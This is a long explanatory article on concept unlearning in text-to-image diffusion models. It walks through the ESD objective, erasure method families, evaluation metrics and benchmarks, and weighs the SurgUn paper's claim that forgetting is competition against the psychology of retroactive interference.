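# Unlearning as representation interference in diffusion models: why forgetting one concept costs others

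## How a diffusion model draws a concept, and what it means to unlearn one

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture by starting with pure noise and removing it a little at a time. Stable Diffusion is the best-known open example. These models train on very large collections of captioned pictures from the web, so they learn things that somebody later wants removed, such as a living painter's style, a studio's cartoon character, or a branded product. Concept unlearning, also called concept erasure, changes a trained model so that it stops drawing one chosen concept (the target concept) but still draws everything else (the retained concepts) as before.

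The second half of that usually fails to some degree. A model that no longer draws horses tends to draw worse donkeys. This loss is called collateral damage, and the question is why it happens and whether it can be avoided. *Forgetting is Competition* (Ranjan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a concept is forgotten because other concepts out-compete it for representations they share. The idea comes from psychology, where retroactive interference means that later learning weakens an older memory. Judging this explanation requires knowing how a model gets from the word "horse" to a picture of a horse.

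### Latent diffusion, step by step

Early diffusion models worked on pixels, which was slow and took a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) moved the diffusion process into a smaller space. They first train an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses a picture $x$ into a smaller array of numbers $z_0$, called the latent, and the other turns latents back into pictures. The diffusion model then works only on latents.

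Training takes the latent of a captioned picture, picks a random timestep $t$ and mixes in Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows, so $z_t$ runs from an almost clean latent to almost pure noise. The network $\epsilon_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, receives the noisy latent, the timestep and the caption $c$, and has to predict the noise that went in. The loss is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over pictures, timesteps and draws of noise:

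$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\|_2^2\,\right]$$

Training on many captioned pictures teaches the network what horses look like, even though this loss has no term for horses, because that information helps it predict the noise when a caption contains "horse". For the purposes of unlearning, what a model has learned about a concept is roughly the difference that the concept's name makes to its noise prediction. The objective worked through below operates on this difference.

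The caption reaches the network in two stages. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one per token (a word or a piece of a word). Cross-attention layers inside the denoising network then bring these vectors to the image. In each such layer, every position in the latent produces a query vector, and every text token produces a key and a value:

$$Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K = W_K\,\tau(c),\quad V = W_V\,\tau(c),\qquad \text{output} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

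Here $\tau(c)$ is the encoded text, $\varphi(z_t)$ is the network's current representation of the latent, $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the three $W$ are learned matrices. The softmax turns the match between a query and all the keys into weights that add up to one, and the query's position receives the sum of the values under those weights. A patch of the image where a horse is forming will give a large weight to the value of the token "horse". Keys and values depend only on the text, which makes $W_K$ and $W_V$ a natural place to edit a concept. But the same two matrices also produce the key and value for "donkey", so an edit aimed at "horse" can change those too.

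To generate a picture, the sampler starts from random noise and repeatedly subtracts part of the predicted noise, commonly over 50 steps. The decoder then turns the final latent into pixels. The early steps fix the coarse layout and the later ones fill in detail. *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses this pattern to decide which steps an unlearning method should act on.

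One more device matters, because unlearning methods turn it around. In classifier-free guidance the network makes two predictions at every step, $\epsilon_c$ with the prompt and $\epsilon_\varnothing$ without it, and the sampler exaggerates the gap between them:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + \alpha\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this is just the prompted prediction. In practice, $\alpha$ is much higher, and 7.5 is common. Suppose one component of the predicted noise is 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with "horse". Guidance at 7.5 then gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45, which moves the component much further in the same direction as the prompt did.

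### U-Nets, transformers and flow matching

The denoising network in Stable Diffusion is a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the latent in stages and then expands it again. It also has attention layers and shortcuts between matching stages. SDXL (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) keeps this design but uses a U-Net three times larger and adds a second text encoder. Diffusion transformers, such as SANA and FLUX, cut the latent into patches and process these as a sequence of tokens instead of using a U-Net. FLUX processes text and image tokens with joint attention, so it has no separate cross-attention block to edit or inspect.

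SANA and FLUX also use a different training method, flow matching. It replaces the noise schedule with a straight line between the clean latent $x_0$ and a noise sample $z$, so that the noisy latent is $(1-t)x_0 + tz$. The network predicts the velocity along that line, $z - x_0$, instead of the noise, and the loss is still a squared error. Unlearning methods written for noise predictions have to be adapted to predict velocity, and few have been. Of the eleven methods that Ranjan and colleagues tabulate, only ESD (described below) and their own run on a diffusion transformer.

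### What counts as unlearning

Ideally, unlearning a concept would produce a model equivalent to one trained without it from the start. The wider field of machine unlearning uses the same standard, under which the altered model should behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) point out in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* that this standard is hard even to define for a concept, because a model may have learned a style or an object from a large and unknown part of its data.

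Training a model without the concept also takes a lot of compute. Stable Diffusion 2.0 was trained this way, on a five-billion-image collection filtered to remove explicit images, and its training took 150,000 GPU-hours. The filter still let some explicit images through. On one set of 4,703 prompts, Gandikota and colleagues counted 417 images that a nudity detector flagged, compared with 796 from version 1.4. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari et al., 2023) starts from the premise that nobody will retrain a model for each artist who asks to be left out.

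Even a model retrained from scratch without any images of horses might well produce something horse-like from a sufficiently detailed prompt, if it had trained on donkeys, zebras and saddles. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether the goal was to remove the data or to stop the model from producing such pictures. In practice, researchers set this question aside and compare the unlearned model with the original rather than with a perfectly retrained one.

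Filters are at the other extreme, since they leave the model unchanged. The first release of Stable Diffusion came with a filter on its output, but the code was public, so users could switch it off. Filtering the prompt works no better. In *Forget-Me-Not*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) examine the simplest version, a blacklist of tokens, and conclude that it doesn't make the model forget anything, because a user can search for a new embedding that brings the concept back. A blacklist can also affect other concepts. For example, removing the tokens of "Hillary Clinton" could spoil pictures of Bill Clinton.

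Unlearning in the strict sense therefore changes the weights, so that anyone who has the model file has a model without the concept. But Zhang, Wang and colleagues use a weaker definition of concept forgetting, in which a concept's prompts are separated from its visual content. A model could fully meet this definition and still contain everything needed to draw a horse, as long as the word "horse" no longer produced one. Much of the later dispute over erasure is about whether a given method removes the concept or only disconnects it from its prompts.

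### One objective in full: Erased Stable Diffusion

Gandikota and colleagues introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) in 2023. Later methods still build on it, and nearly all are compared with it. ESD needs only the target's name, not pictures. It uses the original model, with frozen weights $\theta^*$, and a copy with weights $\theta$ that training will change.

The starting point is a wish about probabilities. The new model should produce the same images as the old one, except that an image becomes less likely the more strongly it fits the target $c$:

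$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The exponent $\eta$ sets how severe the penalty is. Taking logarithms and gradients, and using Bayes' rule to replace $P(c\mid x)$, gives

$$\nabla\log P_\theta(x) = \nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x) - \eta\,[\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x\mid c) - \nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x)]$$

For noisy images, these gradients equal the model's noise predictions up to a common factor, so the same combination carries over to the predictions. The training loss asks the new model to reproduce it whenever the prompt is $c$. With $\epsilon_c$ for the trained copy's prediction under that prompt, and a star on the predictions of the frozen original, the loss is

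$$\mathcal{L}_{ESD} = \mathbb{E}\left\|\epsilon_c - \Big(\epsilon^*_\varnothing - \eta\,(\epsilon^*_c - \epsilon^*_\varnothing)\Big)\right\|_2^2$$

The large bracket is the guidance formula with its sign flipped, so ESD moves from the unprompted prediction away from the concept instead of towards it. One round of training goes as follows.

1. The copy in training partly denoises a random latent under the prompt "horse", as far as a randomly chosen timestep. This gives $x_t$.
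2. The frozen original predicts the noise in $x_t$ twice, once with "horse" and once with no prompt.
3. The two predictions combine into the negative target above.
4. A gradient step moves the trained copy's own prediction for "horse" towards that target.

Gandikota and colleagues repeat this 1,000 times with a batch size of one. In the earlier numerical example, the original model predicted 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with "horse", so with $\eta = 1$ the trained copy learns to predict 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 for "horse". If the unprompted prediction is still 0.2, the word now shifts the prediction as far as before but in the opposite direction, and guidance magnifies that shift. At a scale of 7.5, the sampler uses 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.1 − 0.2) = −2.05 instead of 2.45.

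ESD's objective trains the model away from "horse" without specifying what to draw instead, and *All but One* (2023) reports that ESD tends to send the target to completely unrelated concepts. Later summaries are sometimes unclear about this. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), for instance, describes ESD as matching the erased concept to a chosen substitute, but no substitute appears in the formula. Other methods do specify one. Safe self-Distillation Diffusion trains the target's prompt towards the prediction for an empty prompt, which is also ESD's target at $\eta = 0$. Kumari and colleagues train it towards an anchor, typically a broader concept.

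The formula also contains no term for any retained concept, a limitation that *CRCE* (2025) highlights. If the prediction for "donkey" shifts during training, the loss does not penalize the shift. The donkey is protected only because training starts from the original weights, runs briefly, and changes only some of them. Gandikota and colleagues offer two choices of which weights to change. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention weights, for targets such as a named painter's style. ESD-u changes only the other weights, for concepts that can appear without being named.

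The loss is also narrower than the derivation. The derivation penalises horse images whatever the prompt, but the loss acts only under the prompt "horse". Training never includes a prompt about a jockey at a racetrack, so whether the erasure reaches that prompt depends on how far the weight changes spread. The objective therefore does not establish the claim by Gandikota and colleagues that a user with access to the weights cannot get round the erasure, and the claim needs testing.

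"ESD" in a results table can also refer to different procedures. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, train for 200 steps with $\eta = 5$, while *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses 200 steps with $\eta = 1$ and twice the learning rate. For flow-matching models, *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version that replaces noise predictions with velocity predictions and penalizes attention to the target's tokens.

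### The families of methods

Most methods fall into one of four families.

- Closed-form editing, as in UCE and RECE, solves a least-squares problem for new cross-attention matrices and writes in the answer without gradient training.
- Fine-tuning, as in ESD, SalUn and the method of Ranjan and colleagues, changes weights by gradient descent on an unlearning loss.
- Adversarially trained fine-tuning, as in AdvUnlearn and STEREO, also searches for prompts or embeddings that bring the target back, and trains against those.
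- Inference-time blocking, as in SEOT, SAeUron, SLD and SAFREE, leaves the original weights as they are and intervenes during generation, in the text embedding, the guidance or the internal activations.

The last family is closer to a filter than the others are, because a user who has the weights can run them without the intervention. The distinctions between the other families are not sharp either. AdvUnlearn, for example, builds on ESD's loss, but in the configuration that *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) adopts, it changes the text encoder and not the U-Net.

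### How researchers score the result

To evaluate unlearning, researchers usually generate a few hundred images from fixed prompts and label them with a classifier. Three common measures, UA, IRA and CRA, come from *UnlearnCanvas* (2024), a benchmark of 20 object classes and 50 painting styles. Wang and colleagues add three more, which distinguish near concepts from far ones and direct prompts from indirect ones. The table uses "horse" as the target concept.

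| Measure | What the prompts name | What the score is | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning accuracy (UA) | The target: "horse" | Share of images that the classifier does not label as the target | High |
| Indirect recovery rate (IRR) | The target's usual context without its name: a jockey, a racetrack | Share of images that the classifier labels as the target | Low |
| In-domain retain accuracy (IRA) | Retained concepts in the target's domain: other objects | Share of images with the correct label | High |
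| Cross-domain retain accuracy (CRA) | Concepts in another domain: painting styles | Share of images with the correct label | High |
| Neighbour preservation (NP) | Neighbours, the retained concepts close to the target: donkey, pony | Share correct after unlearning divided by share correct before, averaged over neighbours | High |
| Control preservation (CP) | Unrelated concepts: cactus, jellyfish | The same ratio, averaged over controls | High |

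Suppose an unlearned model produces 200 images from prompts that name a horse, and the classifier still labels 12 of them "horse". Then UA is 1 − 12/200, or 94%. With 200 images, the margin of error is about three points either way, so a method at 94% and one at 96% are not clearly different. For NP, suppose the classifier correctly labels 80 of 100 donkey images from the original model and 60 of 100 from the unlearned one. The donkey's ratio is 60/80, or 75%, and NP is the average of these ratios over all the neighbours.

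A ruined model that produces only grey mush scores close to 100% on UA because its images don't show the target, so UA means little without a retention measure beside it. Classifier mistakes can also raise UA. Wang and colleagues use CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to choose among 65 labels, and it missed ten of 100 labelled pictures of dogs. When dog is the target, each such miss counts as a success for unlearning. The baseline for IRR is the original model, with nothing erased, which shows the target in only 58.7% of images from context prompts, averaged over five targets.

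IRA needs the most care because papers compute it over different images. In *UnlearnCanvas* it covers everything else in the target's domain, so for an object it averages over the nineteen other classes, few of which may resemble the target. If the model lost one close neighbour and kept the other eighteen perfectly, IRA would drop by only about five points. Ranjan and colleagues report this version. Wang and colleagues pool 500 images of candidate neighbours with 150 of unrelated controls, so damage to neighbours dominates the score. They also don't divide by the original model's accuracy, which averages only 70.45%, so an IRA of 60% in their results means the model has lost about a seventh of its original accuracy.

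## The argument that forgetting is competition

UA and the retention scores measure how much a model has forgotten and what else it has lost, but not why. Ranjan and colleagues base their unlearning method, SurgUn, on an explanation from the psychology of memory. Their preprint dates from 1 March 2026. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) has a web page for the paper, but the page gives only the title and abstract, with no track, workshop or decision, so it doesn't establish that the paper passed review for the main conference.

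The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A diffusion model spreads each concept over many weights, and different concepts share those weights.
2. When people learn new responses to an old cue, the old response gets weaker, because the responses compete.
3. Training a model to connect the target's prompt with other concepts sets up the same kind of competition.
4. Such training should therefore make the model forget the target. If the competitors are varied and stay fixed throughout training, the model should keep its other concepts.

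To unlearn "bird", for example, SurgUn trains the model to associate the prompt with distractors from a fixed set of 100, such as a candle, a building and a piece of cheese.

Some direct evidence supports the first premise. When Ranjan and colleagues updated one attention block at a time, most blocks could suppress the target, and many of those updates also damaged retained concepts. The second premise is a claim about people, and the third is the analogy itself, which needs the most scrutiny. The claim about retained concepts in step 4 doesn't come from the psychology, so its support has to come from the experiments with diffusion models.

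Those experiments do show that distractors help. When Ranjan and colleagues used a version of their loss that only pushes the prompt away from the target, it did worse in most blocks. But they report only the average of UA, IRA and CRA for this test, so we can't tell whether the model forgot less of the target or lost more of everything else. Another of their experiments suggests that distractors mainly help retention. Cutting the pool of distractors to a quarter lowered UA only from 100% to 95%, while IRA fell from 92% to 78% and CRA from 87% to 59%.

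This supports the claim that varied competitors help a model forget one thing without losing others. It is weaker evidence that competition causes the forgetting. ESD uses no specified competitor, yet in the same paper's comparison it reaches a UA of 98.58% on painting styles, slightly above SurgUn's 97.79% on Stable Diffusion v1.5. Counting whatever replaces the target in the picture as a competitor would reconcile this result with the claim, but every case of forgetting would then count as competition, whatever its cause, and the claim would no longer predict anything.

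### What the word-list experiments measure

The standard experiment on retroactive interference uses pairs of words or nonsense syllables. A volunteer first learns an A-B list, in which every cue has a response, such as "table–river". She then learns an A-C list, with the same cues and new responses, such as "table–candle". Finally, the experimenter gives her the cues and asks for the first responses. A control group learns A-B, skips A-C and takes the same test after the same delay. If the control group recalls 16 of 20 responses on average and the other group recalls 9, learning the second list reduced average recall by seven responses.

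In the unlearning case, A is the prompt "bird", B is a picture of a bird, and the distractor pictures are C.

MacLeod, in *Interference theory* (2024), traces this research back to the 1890s. Jenkins and Dallenbach (1924), whom Ranjan and colleagues cite for the theory, used a simpler design than A-B, A-C. Two students lived and slept in the laboratory, learned lists at different times of day and night, and took tests after a period of sleep or ordinary waking life. They forgot much less after sleep. Because the same amount of time had passed in both cases, time alone could not explain the difference, and Jenkins and Dallenbach attributed forgetting to "the interference, inhibition, or obliteration of the old by the new".

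That phrase could mean that new memories obliterate old ones or that they only outcompete them, in which case the old ones might still exist. Comparing sleep with waking can't show which happened. McGeoch, whose 1932 paper made retroactive interference the leading explanation of forgetting, leaned towards survival. In his account, old and new responses compete when the cue appears, so a volunteer who answers "candle" may still have "river" in memory. He also held that a memory can fail to come back because the right cue is missing.

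Ranjan and colleagues also cite Underwood (1957) for retroactive interference, but that article is mainly about proactive interference, in which earlier learning harms later learning. Bergström had shown this effect in 1893. He timed people as they sorted a deck of 80 cards into piles, then moved the piles and had them sort again. The second sort took considerably longer because the old habit got in the way. Underwood compared studies that tested volunteers on a list 24 hours after they learned it. The more lists they had learned before that one, the less of it they remembered. He concluded that earlier experiments had exaggerated the normal rate of forgetting, perhaps threefold, because their volunteers had already learned so many lists.

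The misplaced citation does little to weaken the argument, since many other studies document the retroactive effect. But Underwood's result shows that old associations can also weaken new ones. In unlearning, the picture of a bird is the older association and the distractors are the newer ones, so the theory doesn't guarantee that the distractors will remain dominant.

### Competition and "unlearning" in people

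If competition were the whole explanation, a stronger second list should produce more wrong answers from that list. Melton and Irwin (1940) tested this by having volunteers learn one list, practise a second for varying numbers of trials, and then relearn the first. *Interference and Forgetting*, an encyclopedia entry, reports that more practice on the second list caused more retroactive interference, but that at high levels of practice volunteers gave fewer second-list words by mistake. Competition alone could not explain this, so Melton and Irwin added a second factor, which they first called "Factor X" and then proposed was unlearning.

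In the two-factor theory, retroactive interference comes from both unlearning and competition. Unlearning happens while the second list is being learned. The cue "table" still brings "river" to mind, but "river" is now wrong and earns no reward, so the link between the two weakens. Competition happens later, at the test. The theory predicts that the second list will harm memory of the first more than the first harms memory of the second, because only the first list undergoes unlearning. Melton and von Lackum found this pattern in 1941.

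Separating the factors required a better test. Briggs (1954) asked people for the first response that each cue brought to mind. First-list responses became rarer as people learned the second list, then partly returned after learning ended (spontaneous recovery). But a person who gives the new response, "candle", first might know the old one, "river", just as well as before. Barnes and Underwood (1959) therefore asked for both responses. As second-list learning progressed, people recalled more of the new responses and fewer of the old ones, even though they no longer had to choose between them. This is good evidence that the old link had weakened.

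Even so, Barnes and Underwood did not think the response had disappeared from memory. They compared the effect to extinction, in which an animal stops producing a learned response when the reward stops but has not forgotten it. An earlier experiment by Underwood (1948) fits this reading. Five hours after learning two lists, people recalled the second better than the first. After two days they recalled both equally well, because they had forgotten part of the second list and apparently none of the first.

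Recognition tests are also relevant because they show people the old response, so people only have to judge whether it is familiar. Heine (1914) found strong retroactive interference in recall but none in recognition, which suggests that the memories had survived. Peixotto (1947) later found interference in recognition too, so the evidence from these tests is mixed.

A dispute about eyewitness memory shows that whether a memory seems impaired can depend on the test. In experiments by Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), people saw slides of a car at one kind of road sign and then answered a question that mentioned another kind. When they later had to choose between the two signs, many chose the one from the question. Loftus and colleagues concluded that the new information had altered the memory. McCloskey and Zaragoza (1985) challenged this conclusion by having people choose between the original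 item and a new one instead of the suggested one. Without the competing item in the test, they found no evidence that memory for the original had suffered.

Relearning can also test whether a memory survives. Ebbinghaus, who began the experimental study of memory in 1885, measured how much faster a person learns a list the second time. If a list took 20 trials at first and takes 8 now, the savings are 60%, which shows that some memory of the list survived even if the person could recall none of it beforehand. Slow relearning is harder to interpret, because the newer list can also interfere with relearning. Postman and Alper (1946) used relearning as their test and found retroactive interference when the lists were up to 16 days apart. The effects were largest when the second list came a day after the first or just before the test.

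Psychologists still disagree about how much of this theory to keep. Wixted (2004) writes that unlearning, spontaneous recovery and response competition once seemed a compelling explanation of how prior learning causes forgetting, but that contrary evidence had discredited it more than 30 years earlier. MacLeod is more favourable, and thinks that Melton and Irwin still capture the essentials. He considers competition secure and the evidence for unlearning, perhaps in the form of extinction, substantial. He adds that context also matters, and that unlearning's place in computational models of memory is less certain than competition's. Ranjan and colleagues therefore borrow a respectable theory, but its account of what happens to the old memory remains unsettled.

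### Neural networks forget more abruptly

Neural networks can also forget old material when they learn new material. In *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989), McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on sums involving the number one and then on sums involving two, and it soon failed the first set. They also trained a network on word lists modelled on those Barnes and Underwood had given to people. After learning the second list, the network forgot the first almost completely, whereas people had remembered about half. Later writers often call this effect catastrophic forgetting.

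Catastrophic forgetting happens because a network stores everything it has learned in one set of weights, and gradient descent changes those weights to reduce the error on the current examples. If the old examples are absent, the loss does not penalize forgetting them. The shared weights in premise 1 let a distractor compete with the target, but they also let the training damage concepts that should have stayed. When Ranjan and colleagues removed "flower" from SDXL, the flowers were gone after 400 training steps and other concepts showed only minor flaws, but by step 600 the model had begun to forget unrelated concepts catastrophically.

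Given the word-list experiments, we should expect some of this damage. Robinson (1920) had 15 people study four-digit numbers and then do something else, such as multiplying, reading prose or studying more numbers. Only studying more numbers made their recall considerably worse. Later experiments generally confirmed that similar material harms recall more, which fits the observation that a model that has unlearned horses tends to draw worse donkeys. But McGovern (1964) found that even people who learned an unrelated second list recalled less of the first than people who learned no second list.

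It is harder to see why varied distractors should protect retained concepts. SurgUn trains the target's prompt towards pictures of candles and cheese, but it doesn't train the prompts "candle" and "cheese" on their own pictures, so the distractors don't give the model practice at the concepts they depict. Ranjan and colleagues suggest that a varied set spreads the target's influence over many alternatives and stops it collapsing onto a single substitute. That may be right, and their results with smaller pools fit it. But it is a hypothesis about networks, and the A-B, A-C literature gives no independent reason to expect it.

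### Lost access or lost content

The psychological theory leaves open what happens to the old memory, and so do Ranjan and colleagues. They write in their abstract that new memories can "overwrite, suppress, or impede access to" old ones. They say that retroactive interference in humans weakens an association without erasing it, and they describe their own loss function as weakening the link between a prompt and a concept. But they also say that unlearning a painter such as Dalí or Munch removes the whole range of imagery that the model associates with him.

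If the model has only lost access to the target, it can still produce it, and a different prompt or a little training might bring it back. If training has overwritten the target, no prompt should bring it back, and the model should have to relearn it almost from scratch.

| Observation | If access is lost | If content is lost |
|---|---|---|
| A different cue, such as a painting's title or a context in which the target usually appears | The target returns | The target appears no more often than in a model that never learned it |
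| Brief training on pictures of the target | The model relearns it faster than a model that never knew it | The model has no such advantage |
| Further training on unrelated pictures | The target may return as the competitors weaken | The target stays absent |
| Internal representations of pictures of the target | They still carry more information about it than those of a retrained model | They resemble those of a retrained model |

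Each row needs a comparison with a model that never saw the target. A network trained on donkeys will learn horses faster, so fast learning alone doesn't prove that an old memory survived. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) makes this comparison explicit, using a model retrained without the unwanted data as the reference. It splits a model into $h$, which turns an input $x$ into an internal representation, and $g$, which turns that representation into an output, so that $f(x) = g(h(x))$. An unlearning method can succeed when judged by the outputs of $f$ while $h$ still contains recoverable information about what the model was meant to forget. Where retraining is impractical, a substitute might be to teach the model an invented animal of similar complexity and check whether it relearns the "forgotten" one faster.

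Such tests are also better at showing that a target survived than that it was erased. If the target comes back faster or more easily than in the comparison model, some of it must have survived. If it doesn't come back, perhaps nobody has tried the right cue. Slow relearning is ambiguous, as it is in people, because competitors may be holding the target back. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) uses ease of recovery to test unlearned diffusion models and concludes that current methods mostly suppress outputs.

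Ranjan and colleagues report no relearning test that would settle whether SurgUn removes content. Their best evidence that it does is that a model trained to forget a painter's style also stops reproducing his famous paintings, which the training didn't target individually. This suggests that the effect extends beyond one association between a name and a style. In psychological terms, it looks more like inhibition, in which competition weakens the old response itself and not just its link to one cue. But a change at a point that prompts for the style and prompts for the paintings both depend on would have the same result, and could leave the content intact elsewhere in the model.

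SurgUn's method suggests that the model loses access to a concept rather than the concept itself. SurgUn trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights, in a single attention block and freezes all the others. For Stable Diffusion v1.5, the adapter is a 4.8 MB file that leaves the base weights unchanged, so anyone who can detach it can recover the original model. Merging the adapter into the weights would prevent this, but 15 of the model's 16 attention blocks would still be unchanged. If premise 1 is right and concepts are spread across the network, changing one block can stop the model from using what the others hold but can hardly overwrite it. Complete erasure by this method is therefore unlikely under the same premise that makes competition plausible.

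Both readings could be true. Training could block the main route to a concept and also destroy some of the concept's detail, much as Melton and Irwin thought competition and unlearning operate together. The distinction is also less sharp in a network than in the word-list experiments, because the same kind of weights both direct a prompt to a concept and determine how the concept looks.

### Where the analogy is weak

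Some evidence suggests that competition produces human-like forgetting in artificial systems. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) examines embedding models, which turn items such as sentences into vectors for storage and search. Time alone caused no forgetting in these models, but retrieval declined as competing memories accumulated, following a power law with an exponent of 0.460 ± 0.183, close to the human value of about 0.5. The vectors have between 384 and 1,024 dimensions, but most of their variation lies in only about 16, which leaves little room to keep memories apart. *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* (2025) also links the forgetting of learned token pairs in language models to competition from similar vocabulary, but only as speculation.

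In the embedding study, however, the old vectors stay in storage and only become harder to retrieve. Unlearning a diffusion model changes the weights, which are the storage. Some psychological models come closer to this, such as CHARM, a model of human memory from the 1980s in which all memories add up in a single trace and each new one makes the others noisier. But adding a new memory doesn't subtract an old one, whereas gradient descent keeps changing the weights as long as the model's prediction differs from the target in the loss.

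Besides training the prompt towards the distractors, SurgUn's loss pushes it away from the target. This push is perhaps closer to Melton and Irwin's unlearning, in which the old response comes up and turns out to be wrong, than to competition. A volunteer learning an A-C list is never directly told to move as far as possible from the old response, "river".

People can recover old responses over hours or days without practicing the list again, perhaps because their mental context drifts. A diffusion model can't recover a forgotten concept this way, because its weights don't change between uses. The nearest equivalent is recovery during later training on something else, but that training could either weaken the competitors or damage the target further.

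The work on SurgUn has no counterpart yet to Melton and Irwin's test, which counted how often people gave a second-list response by mistake. An equivalent test would count how often the prompt for an erased concept produces one of the trained distractors, and whether that number rises or falls as training continues. Ranjan and colleagues classify what their models generate in place of an erased style, and they find the results spread over about 30 classes with no dominant substitute. But those classes are other painting styles, while the distractors are animals, landmarks, vehicles and everyday objects, so the count can't show whether the distractors replaced the target.

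## Deciding what to erase and finding the concepts that share its representation

Anyone who wants to remove a concept first has to decide which pictures count as examples of it. This is hard even for cats, because researchers disagree about whether kittens count. If concepts compete for shared representations, anyone removing one also needs to know which others share its representation.

### Where the target ends

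EraseBench, a benchmark from 2025, tests a model that has unlearned "cat" on four groups of concepts. The model should no longer draw the cat itself or paraphrases of it (kitten, tabby and British Shorthair), but it should still draw similar animals (lynx, tiger and panther) and unrelated things such as houses. Ranjan and colleagues use these groups to test SurgUn. Wang and colleagues instead count kitten among the neighbours of "cat" that the model should still draw, along with lynx, leopard, tiger and cheetah.

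The table gives some of Ranjan and colleagues' results. They call the numbers "unlearning accuracy", but the arrows in their column headings show that each number is the rate at which a concept still appears.

| Concept | Aim in EraseBench | Aim in Wang and colleagues | SurgUn (SD v1.5) | AdvUnlearn | ESD | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Remove | Remove | 0.0 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
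| Kitten | Remove | Keep | 0.0 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Tabby | Remove | – | 0.0 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| British Shorthair | Remove | – | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Lynx | Keep | Keep | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| Tiger | Keep | Keep | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Panther | Keep | – | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

After SurgUn, the model draws no kittens but still draws most lynxes and tigers. This result is close to ideal under EraseBench's grouping, which treats kittens as part of the target. Wang and colleagues instead treat kittens as one of the target's five neighbours, so under their grouping the same result means that the model has completely lost a neighbour.

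The definition can also change which method looks better. Over lynx and tiger alone, SurgUn averages 0.89 and AdvUnlearn about 0.87. If kitten joins the retained concepts, SurgUn drops to 0.59 and AdvUnlearn stays at 0.87. (Cat is also one of the three objects on which Ranjan and colleagues tuned SurgUn, so these scores may flatter it a little.)

It's hard to imagine anyone wanting a model that can draw kittens but not cats. The other animals that Wang and colleagues test raise the same problem. Their neighbours of "dog" are puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, all of which are dogs, and their neighbours of "horse" include mare, stallion and foal. It makes sense to remove a specific concept and keep the general one, for example to make a model forget one cartoon mouse but still draw mice. Removing the general concept while keeping the specific ones is close to a contradiction, so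 some of what Wang and colleagues count as collateral damage is what an ordinary user would call successful unlearning.

Their scoring keeps the two apart because the classifier must choose a single label for each picture, so a picture labeled "labrador" doesn't count as a dog. An unlearned model could therefore generate labradors for the prompt "dog" and still get a high UA, as long as the classifier recognized the breed.

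*I-CARE* (Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas, 2026) excludes such cases from its method for studying collateral damage. No concept in a test may contain another, so perfectly unlearning one would leave the others unchanged. For example, the list could not include both "George W. Bush" and "the USA president during 9/11". The rule doesn't determine which definition of "cat" to choose, but it prevents a test from requiring the model to both lose and keep the same picture.

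### How to measure overlap

Once the target is fixed, the next step is to find out how much of its representation other concepts use. Wang and colleagues define an overlap coefficient, κ, for this purpose (their own name for it is the entanglement coefficient). When the model processes a prompt, a given layer produces a vector, which we can think of as a point in a space with many dimensions. The points from all prompts whose pictures contain a horse make up the horse's region, $R_{\text{horse}}$. Isolated points have no volume, so Wang and colleagues thicken each region by including everything within a distance ρ of one of its points. For a target $u$ and other concepts $c$,

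$$\kappa = \frac{\text{vol}\Big(R_u^{(\rho)} \cap \bigcup_{c \neq u} R_c^{(\rho)}\Big)}{\text{vol}\Big(R_u^{(\rho)}\Big)}$$

This is the fraction of the target's thickened region that other concepts also occupy. It is 0 if they occupy none of it and 1 if they occupy all of it.

Taken literally, the definition makes κ depend heavily on which other concepts are on the list. Every picture of a horse is also a picture of an animal, so the region for "horse" lies inside the region for "animal". If "animal" is on the list, κ for "horse" is 1, regardless of what the model has learned. κ can be below 1 only if the list leaves out such broader concepts.

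Nobody can directly compute volumes in a space with so many dimensions, so Wang and colleagues use samples to compute an estimate of κ, called κ̂, as follows.

1. They write 50 prompts per concept from shared templates, so that only the concept's name differs, and run them through Stable Diffusion v1.4.
2. At step 25 of 50, they read the output of a cross-attention layer in the middle of the U-Net and average it over all positions in the image. This is mean pooling, and it leaves one vector per prompt.
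3. They pick ten plausible neighbours for the target and three unrelated controls, such as cactus and jellyfish. They average each concept's vectors to get its centre, then compute the distance between every pair of centres in this pool.
4. A candidate becomes a neighbour if its centre is closer to the target's than the 25th percentile of those distances. No control may pass this threshold.
5. They set ρ to the median distance between two of the target's own vectors.
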